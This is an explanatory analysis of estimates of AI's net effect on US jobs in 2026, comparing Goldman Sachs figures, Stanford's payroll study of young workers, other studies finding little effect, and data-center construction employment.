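Goldman's best-known estimate of this kind comes from an April 2026 note by its economist Elsie Peng. She estimated that over the previous year AI had reduced U.S. employment by about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing workers (substitution) and increased it by about 9,000 a month by making workers more productive (augmentation), for a net loss of 16,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*). Peng also estimated that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. The two estimates are consistent, since 16,000 jobs a month is 192,000 a year, or a little over 0.1% of a labor force of about 170 million.

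Augmentation can raise or lower employment. If AI lets an interior designer finish a project in half the time, the same number of projects needs half as many designers. But designers can also charge less, and if customers order more than twice as many projects, employment rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century observation that using coal more efficiently led people to burn more of it.

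To separate substitution from augmentation, Peng scored each occupation on both. She combined Goldman's existing scores for how easily AI could displace workers with an index from economists at the International Monetary Fund, which rates how much an occupation still needs human judgment, creativity and interpersonal skills when AI does some of the tasks. Customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, but designers score higher on augmentation because their work is less structured and often requires site visits. Telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors have the highest substitution risk, according to Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026). Judges, education workers and construction managers are among those with the most augmentation potential.

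The scores describe what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not any employer uses it. Peng estimated the effect on jobs with a regression, which measures how employment varies with the scores. The public summaries don't give the details, but a simplified example with invented numbers shows the principle. Suppose clerks have a substitution score of 0.8 and carpenters 0.1, and that employment grew in a year by 0.3% among clerks and 1.0% among carpenters. Growth was then 0.7 percentage points lower for a score 0.7 higher, or one percentage point lower per full unit. In an occupation of a million people with a score of 0.8, the estimated loss from AI is therefore 0.8%, or 8,000 jobs. Adding up these losses over all occupations gives a national total for substitution, and the same procedure with the augmentation score gives one for augmentation.

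The model in effect uses low-scoring occupations to represent the world without AI. If clerks were doing worse than carpenters for some other reason, the estimate would still count that as an effect of AI. The estimate also misses any effect AI has on all occupations equally. If spending on AI raised demand for clerks and carpenters by the same amount, the difference between them, and therefore the estimate, would not change.

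Peng acknowledged part of this problem. She wrote that the total effect was probably smaller than 16,000 because her estimates don't fully capture hiring for data center construction or the demand for labor from higher productivity and incomes.

She found that the losses fall mainly on young people. In the occupations most exposed to substitution, the gap in unemployment between workers under 30 and those aged 31 to 50 has widened sharply from its pre-pandemic level. The wage gap between these groups has also widened, by about 3.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of substitution exposure, which is a typical difference between occupations.

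### Whether the 11,000 already includes construction

In June 2026 Lichtenberg attributed the drop from Peng's 16,000 to the 11,000 in Goldman's May tracker to data center construction. If so, Goldman would already have subtracted the construction jobs. But in December Lichtenberg described the 11,000 as AI's net drag "in AI-affected industries", which would exclude construction.

The December description is almost certainly correct. The caption of the June article also refers to jobs lost in AI-affected industries. In a podcast Goldman Sachs recorded that month, Briggs said that sectors such as technology, management consulting and graphic design together produce a drag of 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month. He did not name construction among them. *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝*, a Chinese report by 卜 on Goldman's June research, likewise gives a figure of 11,000 jobs a month for industries where AI already has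 established uses.

The arithmetic also makes the June explanation less likely. If Goldman had reached 11,000 by subtracting the roughly 9,000 construction jobs that data centers were adding each month, the drag in the affected industries would have been about 20,000, well above the range Briggs gave in the same month. And Goldman's estimate of the construction gain fell slightly between March and the end of May, so it is hard to see how construction could have cut the monthly drag by 5,000 over that time.

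Two unrelated figures of 9,000 jobs a month may have added to the confusion. One is Peng's estimate for augmentation, which covers jobs in occupations such as teaching and law, where AI may help people do more. The other is the number of jobs that contractors were adding.

| Jobs a month | What Goldman measured | Are data center construction jobs deducted? |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 lost | Substitution, across occupations | No |
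| 9,000 gained | Augmentation, across occupations | Not applicable |
| 16,000 net loss | Substitution minus augmentation | Not fully |
| 10,000 to 15,000 net loss | Industries where AI is already in use | No |
| 11,000 net loss | Industries where AI is already in use | No |

Peng compared occupations, while the tracker measures industries, so the fall from 16,000 to 11,000 is not evidence that AI's effect became smaller. A customer service agent at a bank counts in her estimate but not in a total for call center companies. An accountant at a call center company counts in that total regardless of how AI affects accounting.

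### Goldman's international study

In August 2026 Goldman's economists looked for the same pattern abroad. Employment in call centers was 39% below trend in the United States, 33% below in Canada and 27% below in Germany, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026). Employment in software publishing, advertising and management consulting had also fallen well below trend. Since the second half of 2022, job openings had grown more slowly in industries more exposed to automation by AI, and the relationship was strongest in Germany, Australia and the United States.

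Employment 39% below trend means that call centers employ 61 people for every 100 they would have employed if earlier growth had continued, not that they laid off 39% of their staff. Like Goldman's construction figure, this one depends on the trend used for comparison. A trend that includes the pandemic, when people shopped and banked from home, might have been too steep to last. For many years, companies have also been moving call center work to cheaper countries and customers to websites.

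Still, comparing countries is useful. Briggs blamed US tariffs and lower immigration for much of the American hiring slowdown of 2025, but neither can easily explain a shortfall in German call centers. Higher interest rates could explain part of it, because central banks raised them in all three countries in 2022.

The study also covered more than 800 occupations, where the effects were much smaller. In the United States, France and Canada, 10% exposure to AI was associated with headcount growth only 0.1 percentage points a year lower, according to City AM's *Goldman*. For entry-level workers, the figure was more than 0.2 points in the United States and more than 0.6 in Australia. The August report, quoted by Wilkins, described AI's effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, Goldman was warning in a memo that the effects had become increasingly visible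 in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

An effect of 0.1 points could still mean a loss of tens of thousands of jobs a month. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could automate tasks that make up 25% of US work hours. If average exposure in the August study was also about 25%, the drag would be 0.25 points a year, or around 400,000 jobs. That is 33,000 a month, somewhat more than Peng's 25,000 for substitution. The two measures of exposure may not match, so the calculation shows only that the small coefficient is compatible with a loss of that size.

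### Stanford's study of young workers

The most influential independent study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. It uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for more than 26 million US workers. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 through June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. Payroll records are far more detailed than a government household survey, so the researchers could study a narrow age group within a narrow set of occupations.

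Researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the AI model GPT-4's ratings of each occupation's tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The most exposed occupations therefore have 89 young workers for every 110 they would have had if employment had grown as it did in the other groups. This is the 19% shortfall that newspapers quote, up from 15% in July 2025.

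Workers over 25 show no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the researchers see no sign of widespread job loss. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

The 19% also overstates the number of jobs missing. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes an electrician instead, exposed occupations lose a young worker and less exposed occupations gain one. Both changes widen the gap, even though the graduate has a job. Across all occupations, employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%.

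The firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than letting more of them go. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A tally of announced layoffs would therefore miss nearly all of this change. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that other researchers found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs in California.

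The best evidence that AI is involved comes from data on how people use it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimates for each occupation how often people have Claude do a task for them and how often they use it to help them do the task themselves. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people delegate whole tasks. For workers aged 22 to 25, a typical increase in such use was associated with about 10% lower employment growth over the period, and the relationship weakened steadily with age. In occupations where people mostly use Claude as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially among workers over 40. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this combination.

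The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect, and their own checks show why. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, before and after adjusting for other differences between the occupations. These estimates use firms with records going back to 2018.

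| Adjusted for | Difference in growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with college degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the difference in this test, but adjusting for education cuts it in half. With all three adjustments, the plausible range runs from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of 3, so the result is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

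The interpretation depends on why education matters. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case adjusting for education correctly removes a false signal. But AI is also especially good at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. If AI is the reason graduates are struggling, the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured. There is a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which makes it less likely that education explains everything.

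*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the August update, reports that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, mainly because of education, health care and public administration. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction, but they now depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation. The firms in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the 19% may not hold for the whole country, but government records show broadly similar patterns by age and industry.

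### Studies that find little or no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, has studied the whole labor market instead of one age group. Its researchers track the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, the mix would change unusually fast. In October 2025, Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and two colleagues found that it was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before AI came into wide use, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). Their measures of AI exposure had no clear relationship with changes in employment or unemployment.

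The lab has since repeated the analysis. In a report that Fortune (2026) described in February, it also examined how long people from highly exposed jobs stay unemployed, and concluded that the data mostly showed stability. With data through March 2026, the lab still found no statistically significant fall in employment in the most exposed sectors, according to *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*, a Particle.news summary of news reports.

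These results rule out a large, general disruption, but they don't contradict Goldman. Even Peng's gross figure of 25,000 jobs lost a month adds up to only 300,000 a year, or about 0.2% of US employment. A change of that size wouldn't be visible among ordinary movements in the occupational mix.

Other studies cast doubt on AI as a cause of job losses. Brookings reports that Eckhardt and Goldschlag found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less among workers in occupations more exposed to AI than among other workers. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, and got broadly the same result with several measures of exposure. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

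In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, compares young people with and without college degrees. Graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, but unemployment has risen in both groups over the past three years. The institute concludes that AI is probably not driving the increase. It also finds that 85% of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly.

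This is a good argument against blaming AI for young people's general difficulty finding work. It is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect, since graduates and people without degrees can have trouble for different reasons. A slowdown in restaurants and shops would raise unemployment among people without degrees even if AI were also reducing the hiring of graduates.

### Why the studies disagree

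Some of the conflict comes from measuring different things. Household surveys classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so a study of unemployment among programmers leaves out everyone who trained as a programmer and never found work. If AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring, unemployment by occupation is a poor measure of the effect, while payroll records would show it clearly. The surveys are also much smaller than ADP's database, and a sample of 22-to-25-year-olds in one fifth of all occupations is too small for precise estimates.

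In a commentary for the Cleveland Fed, Kaymak found that unemployment had risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, the opposite of Eckhardt and Goldschlag's result. When the true difference is small, studying a different period or defining exposure differently can reverse the finding.

Some measures of exposure use ratings of the tasks AI could do in principle, which GPT-4 produced for the Stanford study, while others count what people use AI for. Ratings of what is possible treat a surgeon's paperwork and a claims clerk's paperwork alike, although a hospital won't need fewer surgeons because AI writes their notes. If a study mixes occupations where AI replaces people with occupations where it helps them, the losses and gains partly cancel out. In Peng's estimates, gains of 9,000 jobs offset more than a third of the 25,000 lost.

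The AI boom also affects some of the groups that studies use for comparison. Electricians and HVAC technicians, for example, count as less exposed because AI can do little of their work. When data center projects hire more of them, employment in the comparison group grows, and exposed occupations fall further behind even if they lose no jobs. The distortion is probably small in national totals, because the 319,000 data center construction jobs Goldman Sachs counted are a small share of all employment in less exposed occupations. It could matter more for young workers if contractors are taking on many apprentices.

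The hardest problem is timing, because the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and started cutting back that year. Programmers are highly exposed to AI, and they also worked for many of the companies that had overhired. A study that starts in late 2022 can easily attribute the end of that hiring boom to AI. Iscenko and Millet found that job postings fell early, as one would expect if studies had made this error.

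The Stanford researchers answer this well, though not completely. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it has kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. By November 2022, exposed occupations had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations, so the later decline took them below it. But exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and might have done so again without AI. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, also beginning in 2022.

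The evidence supports a small effect so far, concentrated in a few office occupations and among people looking for their first jobs. The main reason to attribute the losses to AI is that they are where AI does whole tasks and have grown as AI has improved. Goldman's estimates of 11,000 to 16,000 jobs a month are plausible, but they have the same weaknesses as the independent studies, and nobody outside the bank has reproduced them.

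### The forecast that AI will displace 9% of workers

Goldman expects the effect to become much larger. Briggs forecasts that AI will displace about 9% of workers, or 15 million people, over a transition of roughly ten years. He assumes AI will raise productivity by 15% once companies have fully adopted it, then multiplies this by the rate at which past technologies displaced workers as they raised productivity.

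Goldman's June research reportedly found that each 1% gain in productivity adds 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points to job destruction over two years. At that rate, a 15% gain would add 7.5 to 9 points, so the 9% forecast seems to use the top of the range. That would fit Briggs's October note, which said "up to" 9%. He added that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%.

A year earlier, in August 2025, Briggs and Dong forecast 6% to 7%, with a range from 3% to 14% depending on their assumptions. They used the same 15% gain in productivity, as Lichtenberg points out, so the increase to 9% must come from a higher estimate of how many workers each gain displaces. Goldman kept the 15% figure even though AI systems have become far more capable since then, and its own researchers found by June that AI coding agents cost less than human developers.

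Most displaced workers in this forecast change jobs rather than stay unemployed. Fifteen million people over ten years is 1.5 million a year, or 125,000 a month, five times Peng's current estimate for substitution. Briggs still expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year. By his figures, the US economy creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million, so a 5% increase in job creation would add 1.5 million jobs a year.

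That leaves open whether job creation will speed up when workers need it to. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said on the same Goldman podcast that no law of economics makes job creation match job destruction. He argued that creation exceeded destruction in the 1950s and 1960s but has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s, which has hurt men without college degrees. He still expects a smaller effect than Briggs does over the next five years, with net losses below 2% to 4%, because most companies lack reliable, easy-to-use applications built on AI models. The two forecasts are closer than they look, because Briggs's 9% includes people who lose a job and find another.

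Neil Thompson, also at MIT, stressed that companies take time to put a new AI ability to use. An AI system needs access to the right records and has to cost less than the employee, and large companies will meet those conditions before small ones. An earlier Goldman Sachs calculation shows how much depends on further adoption and progress. It found that about 2.5% of US jobs would have been at risk if companies everywhere had adopted the uses of AI that existed in August 2025 and cut staff in proportion to the time saved.

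### Whether companies save AI layoffs for recessions

There are few signs of mass displacement today. Employers laid off 1.6 million people, or 1% of the workforce, in September 2026, and new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Goldman Sachs's economists expect another year of low hiring and low layoffs before AI has a larger effect.

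Briggs's explanation is that companies put off automation layoffs until business turns bad. This depends on many companies already having, or soon having, more staff than they need because of AI. It also depends on them keeping the extra staff while sales are growing, since reorganizing a department is disruptive and managers are busy meeting demand. In a recession, there is less work to disrupt and more pressure to cut costs. When sales recover, the company finds it can manage with fewer people and never refills the jobs.

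He bases this on the history of routine jobs, such as those of clerks, secretaries and machine operators. Their share of US employment held steady during expansions and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 without returning to its previous level. Comparing industries, he found that a productivity gain from new technology raised unemployment by an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points when the national rate was already rising. He also found that employment in 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies fell by an extra 4% over five years for every point that the national unemployment rate rose. A recession that raised unemployment by three points would therefore mean an extra loss of about 12%.

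The history fits the argument, but other causes could have produced much of it. Factories lay off machine operators in every recession because people postpone buying cars and appliances. The permanent losses are better evidence of automation, but many factory jobs moved to China after 2001, and those losses were permanent too. The recession of 2020 began with a pandemic and lasted only two months. The 4% figure would also be more convincing if it were compared with the same figure for occupations that technology hadn't affected, because employment falls in most occupations when unemployment rises.

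AI adoption may also be less tied to slumps than earlier automation was. A company that automated a production line had to buy equipment and often close the line to install it, which was easier during a slump. Subscribing to an AI service requires little equipment or downtime. Some companies have not waited for a slump, and job cuts attributed to AI peaked in May 2026, when the economy was growing.

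Low layoffs are just as consistent with the view that AI can't yet replace many workers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually. Narayanan argues that as AI takes over the core of a job, people spend more time supervising and checking its work. If he is right, companies have fewer surplus employees to lay off than Briggs assumes, and the next recession will look much like earlier ones.

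Both views predict few layoffs while the economy grows, so the national totals can't show which is right. Individual industries offer an earlier test, because some shrink even in good years. If Briggs is right, companies with falling sales should cut AI-exposed jobs much more than their other jobs, and should leave them unfilled once sales recover. His argument would be in doubt if exposed office jobs fell no more than usual in a recession, or if companies refilled them afterward. Widespread AI layoffs during an expansion would also count against it.

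## Whether one figure can be subtracted from the other

Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI from the 319,000 construction jobs that data centers have added leaves 111,000, which could be read as AI's net gain in jobs. Neither Fortune nor CFi.CN printed that difference in December, though both drew a conclusion from the gap. Lichtenberg came closer to subtracting in June, when the figures were 136,000 and 212,000, writing that "the blue-collar gains are compensating for the bleeding in entry-level hiring". In Futurism, Wilkins reported only the layoffs and wrote that a few industries seemed to be "taking a real hit".

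### What the subtraction assumes

Subtracting one figure from the other works only if both count the same thing over the same period and leave out nothing important. AI must also have caused every layoff and construction job counted, and both figures must compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. The two figures differ on nearly all of these points.

| | AI-attributed layoffs | Data center construction jobs |
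|---|---|---|
| What Goldman counts | Job cuts that employers announced | Estimated payroll jobs above trend |
| Starting point | May 2023 | 2022 |
| Gross or net | Gross, with nothing deducted for rehiring | Relative to the trend in construction |
| Link to AI | The reason the employer gave | The type of contractor |
| Comparison with a world without AI | None | The construction trend |

Subtracting a running total of layoffs from a number of existing jobs is valid only if every layoff removed a position that would otherwise still exist. Suppose a company laid off 100 support workers in 2023, found that customers disliked its chatbot, and refilled 60 of the positions. The company has lost 40 jobs, but the layoff count still includes all 100. The construction figure covers only existing jobs, so if a contractor hired 100 electricians in 2023 and let 60 go when the data center opened, Goldman's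 estimate includes at most the 40 who remain.

The different starting dates matter mainly for the construction figure. Few employers could have blamed AI for layoffs before May 2023, so starting the layoff count earlier would hardly change the 208,000. But the 319,000 probably includes jobs that contractors filled in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

Both figures include jobs lost or gained for reasons other than AI. Some employers blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and some of the contractors' extra work came from factories and power lines. Technology companies were also building data centers for online shopping, video and business software before the AI boom, and would have continued without it. The comparison with construction's general trend removes only some of the construction jobs unrelated to AI.

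The difference is also small compared with the possible errors. It would disappear if 35% of the excess construction jobs had other causes, or if AI had led employers to cut another 2,600 jobs a month since May 2023 without announcing it, and neither would be surprising.

### The same six months

Comparing the changes between two editions of the tracker at least avoids the problem of the starting dates. Goldman published one edition on May 29, 2026, when the latest payroll data were for April, and the other on December 1, when they were for October. Both changes therefore probably cover May through October. Over those six months, the layoff total rose by 72,000 and the construction estimate rose by 107,000, or 35,000 more.

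That result depends on both numbers. Hiring at the pace Goldman reported in May would account for only 54,000 of the 107,000. The layoff count can also be replaced with one of Goldman's modelled estimates, which also include positions that employers never filled. The table assumes that each monthly estimate held for all six months, although Goldman made the estimates in the spring.

| Measure of losses | Losses in six months | Balance if construction added 107,000 | Balance if construction added 54,000 |
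|---|---|---|---|
| AI-attributed layoffs | 72,000 | +35,000 | −18,000 |
| Net drag in affected industries (11,000 a month) | 66,000 | +41,000 | −12,000 |
| Peng's net loss across occupations (16,000 a month) | 96,000 | +11,000 | −42,000 |
| Peng's loss from substitution alone (25,000 a month) | 150,000 | −43,000 | −96,000 |

Peng's 16,000 is probably the best measure of losses, because it covers all occupations and already deducts the gains from augmentation. Using it puts the balance between a gain of 11,000 and a loss of 42,000, which is tiny in a country with 160 million payroll jobs. It may already include a little data center hiring, so adding all the construction jobs to it could count some of them twice.

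Spending data give some reason to prefer the higher construction figure. In *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September*, Obando (2026) reports a trade group's calculation that spending on data center construction had grown at an annualized rate of 217% since May. That is a rise of about 47% in four months. Employment would have risen by less, since the money also pays for transformers, overtime and higher prices. But a surge in hiring looks more plausible given this growth than it does from the payroll data alone.

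The result also depends on which months are compared, because more than half of the six-month layoff total came in May. From June through November, Challenger counted about 55,000 layoffs, almost the same as the lower construction figure. In November alone, employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts, while the excess in construction grew by perhaps 6,000 jobs.

### A comparison in one unit

Measuring effects on the unemployment rate avoids the mismatch between layoffs and payroll jobs. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to compare actual spending on data centers and their equipment with its trend from 2015 to 2022. He estimated that by the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point.

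Peng estimated that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 point through its effects on workers' jobs. Taken at face value, the two effects cancel out, since each equals about 170,000 people in a labor force of 170 million.

This is a fairer comparison than 319,000 minus 208,000, because both estimates are differences from a world without the thing they measure. Furman's estimate also allows for knock-on effects. Construction workers spend their wages, which creates other jobs, but the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which hurts homebuilding. Still, the two economists used different models and periods, and because of rounding, an effect of "0.1 point" could be anything from 85,000 to 255,000 people.

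The balance changes again if it includes the stock market, because AI has made shareholders richer and they spend some of the gain. Furman estimates that, with this spending included, the boom has lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points, or about 500,000 people. But a fall in share prices could reverse much of this. In the model, if the building boom and the stock gains both ended, economic growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. Furman cautions that this is one model and not the definitive answer.

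### What neither figure includes

Goldman's construction figure leaves out the factory jobs that the AI boom creates, such as making chips, assembling servers, and building the transformers and switchgear that connect a data center to the grid. In *The AI Buildout Is Now What’s Powering the Job Market*, Sen (2026) found that four industries accounted for essentially all of the net job growth in US construction and manufacturing in 2026. Three are branches of construction, and the fourth makes electrical equipment, appliances and components. Many of the other factory jobs are abroad, because the United States imports most of its computers.

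AI companies also hire researchers, engineers and salespeople. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that the companies that develop AI models now produce a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Neither of Goldman's figures includes these companies' new employees, or the people who find work because AI makes something cheaper and customers then buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere.

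On the other side, the layoff count leaves out jobs that employers never advertised, and neither figure deducts work that data centers have crowded out. A data center competes with other projects for electricians, equipment and loans. According to Furman, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13% over the past year, after adjustment for construction costs. Spending on factories fell by 22%, and spending on offices and warehouses fell by 13% each. Excluding data centers, computers and communications equipment, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, a drop worth more than $200 billion a year.

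Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, says total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. In the bank's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), he said one would expect an opportunity as great as AI to increase investment, "but we have not done that in the aggregate". Furman finds that business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982. Both findings can be true because McKay's total includes housing investment, which has shrunk.

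Data centers did not cause all of this decline. Interest rates were already high because of the fight against inflation, and factory construction had been unusually strong after the subsidies of 2022. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many construction jobs elsewhere have been lost because of the boom.

Crowding out also distorts the subtraction. Suppose the data center boom pushes up interest rates and homebuilders cut 10,000 jobs as a result. The true balance falls by 10,000, but the construction trend also falls, which raises the number of data center jobs counted as above trend. If data center contractors account for 40% of construction jobs, and Goldman compares them with all of construction, the homebuilders' cuts would add about 4,000 jobs to its estimate.

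### Whether AI is a boom in capital spending

Fortune drew a more modest conclusion than the subtraction implies. Lichtenberg argued that AI looks for now "more like a capital expenditure boom than a productivity revolution". Capital expenditure is what companies spend on lasting assets such as buildings and machines. CFi.CN's version contrasted the boom with a wave of white-collar replacement instead, which is a different claim because AI could raise productivity without replacing many people.

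The December tracker put AI-related capital spending at more than $1 trillion worldwide for 2026, and US investment in AI hardware at $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. Five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) account for much of the global total. Together they invested about $97 billion this way in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) reports projections of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Furman calculates that spending on data centers and their equipment is already a larger share of GDP than spending in the telecom boom of the late 1990s.

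Like the layoff count, the $697 billion has no counterfactual. Goldman measures it from the 2022 level, but companies would have bought more computers by 2026 even without an AI boom. Furman measures extra spending against a growing trend and gets 1.3% of GDP, or roughly $440 billion. The two definitions don't match exactly, but the trend probably accounts for much of the difference. Higher prices also account for some of the growth, since Carollo and colleagues found that the boom had raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs.

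#### Imports

Furman assumes that companies import about 90% of the extra computers and 80% of the extra communications equipment, but only 10% of the construction. The extra spending equals 1.3% of GDP, so under these assumptions about 1 percentage point goes to foreign producers and only 0.3 points add directly to US output. Trade data suggest that the imported share could be even higher.

This weakens Lichtenberg's inference from the size of the boom to its effect on American hiring, though it doesn't refute the claim that there is a boom. Lichtenberg wrote that companies are putting money into "concrete, steel, and switchgear" faster than they are replacing people, but dollars and people can't be compared that way. Also, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus goes on computing equipment, and only the remaining third on the building and its power supply.

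#### Productivity

The second half of Fortune's claim, that there has been no productivity revolution, may well be true, but the layoff count is poor evidence for it. Productivity is output per hour worked, so if a company keeps all its engineers and they finish twice as many projects in the same hours, their productivity doubles without a layoff. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, in which executives said AI had made their firms more productive mainly by helping them innovate and meet demand, and less by cutting costs. Measured gains were smaller than the executives believed.

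Companies may also keep people they don't need. In November, Lichtenberg reported that skeptics of Goldman's forecasts think bosses keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output. If the skeptics are right, layoffs would stay low even if AI made many employees unnecessary.

Direct measurements are more useful. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. Furman sees signs of a small effect but calls them debatable. In a few industries that use AI heavily, however, output per worker is rising fast while payrolls shrink, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). In those industries, the same change may be causing both the productivity gain and the job losses.

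Studies of individual workers find much larger productivity gains than the national data show. Goldman's May tracker put the average gain at 23% in academic studies and 33% in companies' own accounts, as Lichtenberg reported in June. The national effect can still be small because most people use AI for only part of their work, if at all. If AI makes someone 23% more productive in a tenth of their working hours, their total output rises by about 2%. If only a quarter of workers use it that much, the national gain is around half a percent.

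Weak profits don't rule out productivity gains from AI, because competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers. In August, Goldman found that higher spending on AI had not brought a corresponding rise in earnings, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo found "zero financial payoff" outside the big technology companies.

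#### Timing

A boom in capital spending can also be the early part of a productivity revolution. Factories began switching from steam to electric power in the 1890s, but electricity did not overtake steam in American manufacturing until around 1920, and the switch was not complete until the 1940s. Rinehart (2026) gave this example in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, drawing on work by the economic historian Paul David. An observer in 1900 could have seen spending on generators and wiring but little effect on output per worker.

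The order of events is therefore weak evidence about where AI is heading. Heavy investment with few layoffs would come before either mass displacement or a bust in which the data centers never earn back their cost. Lichtenberg's "for now" makes the claim defensible as a description of 2026, but the claim is little help in predicting 2030. AI may spread faster than electricity did because companies don't have to rebuild their factories to use it.

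### Displaced tasks and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist, and Pascual Restrepo developed the most widely used theory of how automation affects employment, set out in their 2019 article *Automation and New Tasks*. They treat production as a collection of tasks that either people or machines can do. In simplified form:

change in demand for labor = productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect

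The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines take over tasks from people. The productivity effect is the extra demand for workers in the remaining tasks when automation makes production cheaper. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks that people do better than machines. If an insurer uses AI to process claims, for example, its clerks lose that work, which is the displacement effect. If cheaper processing lets the insurer lower its prices and sell more policies, it needs more agents, which is the productivity effect. If it also hires people for the new task of checking the AI's decisions, those jobs come from the reinstatement effect.

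Briggs's list of the jobs AI could create fits this scheme well. In Goldman's March article, he expected demand for people with AI skills and for new specialized occupations in fields such as health care, both of which involve new tasks. He also expected higher incomes to create jobs as people spend more on services that were already possible, which is closer to the productivity effect. Goldman Sachs's example is the about 1 million workers in pet care, nail salons, tutoring and athletic coaching, in occupations that emerged over the last 30 years.

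Building data centers mostly belongs in neither group. Electricians pulled cable and contractors installed chillers long before AI. Some of the work is new, because AI campuses pack far more power into the same space than older data centers and need different cooling, but most of an electrician's tasks there would be familiar from a hospital or factory. AI has increased demand for existing tasks because companies want more buildings and machines for it, and that demand lasts as long as they keep building.

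The construction work could last for many years. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that companies will complete 183 gigawatts of US data center capacity by 2032, at an average cost of about 3.6% of GDP a year, with more to follow. For an electrician deciding whether to take a job, ten years of demand may be as good as a permanent change. But that demand would end if AI companies stopped expanding, whereas demand for people to check an insurer's AI would continue for as long as the insurer used it.

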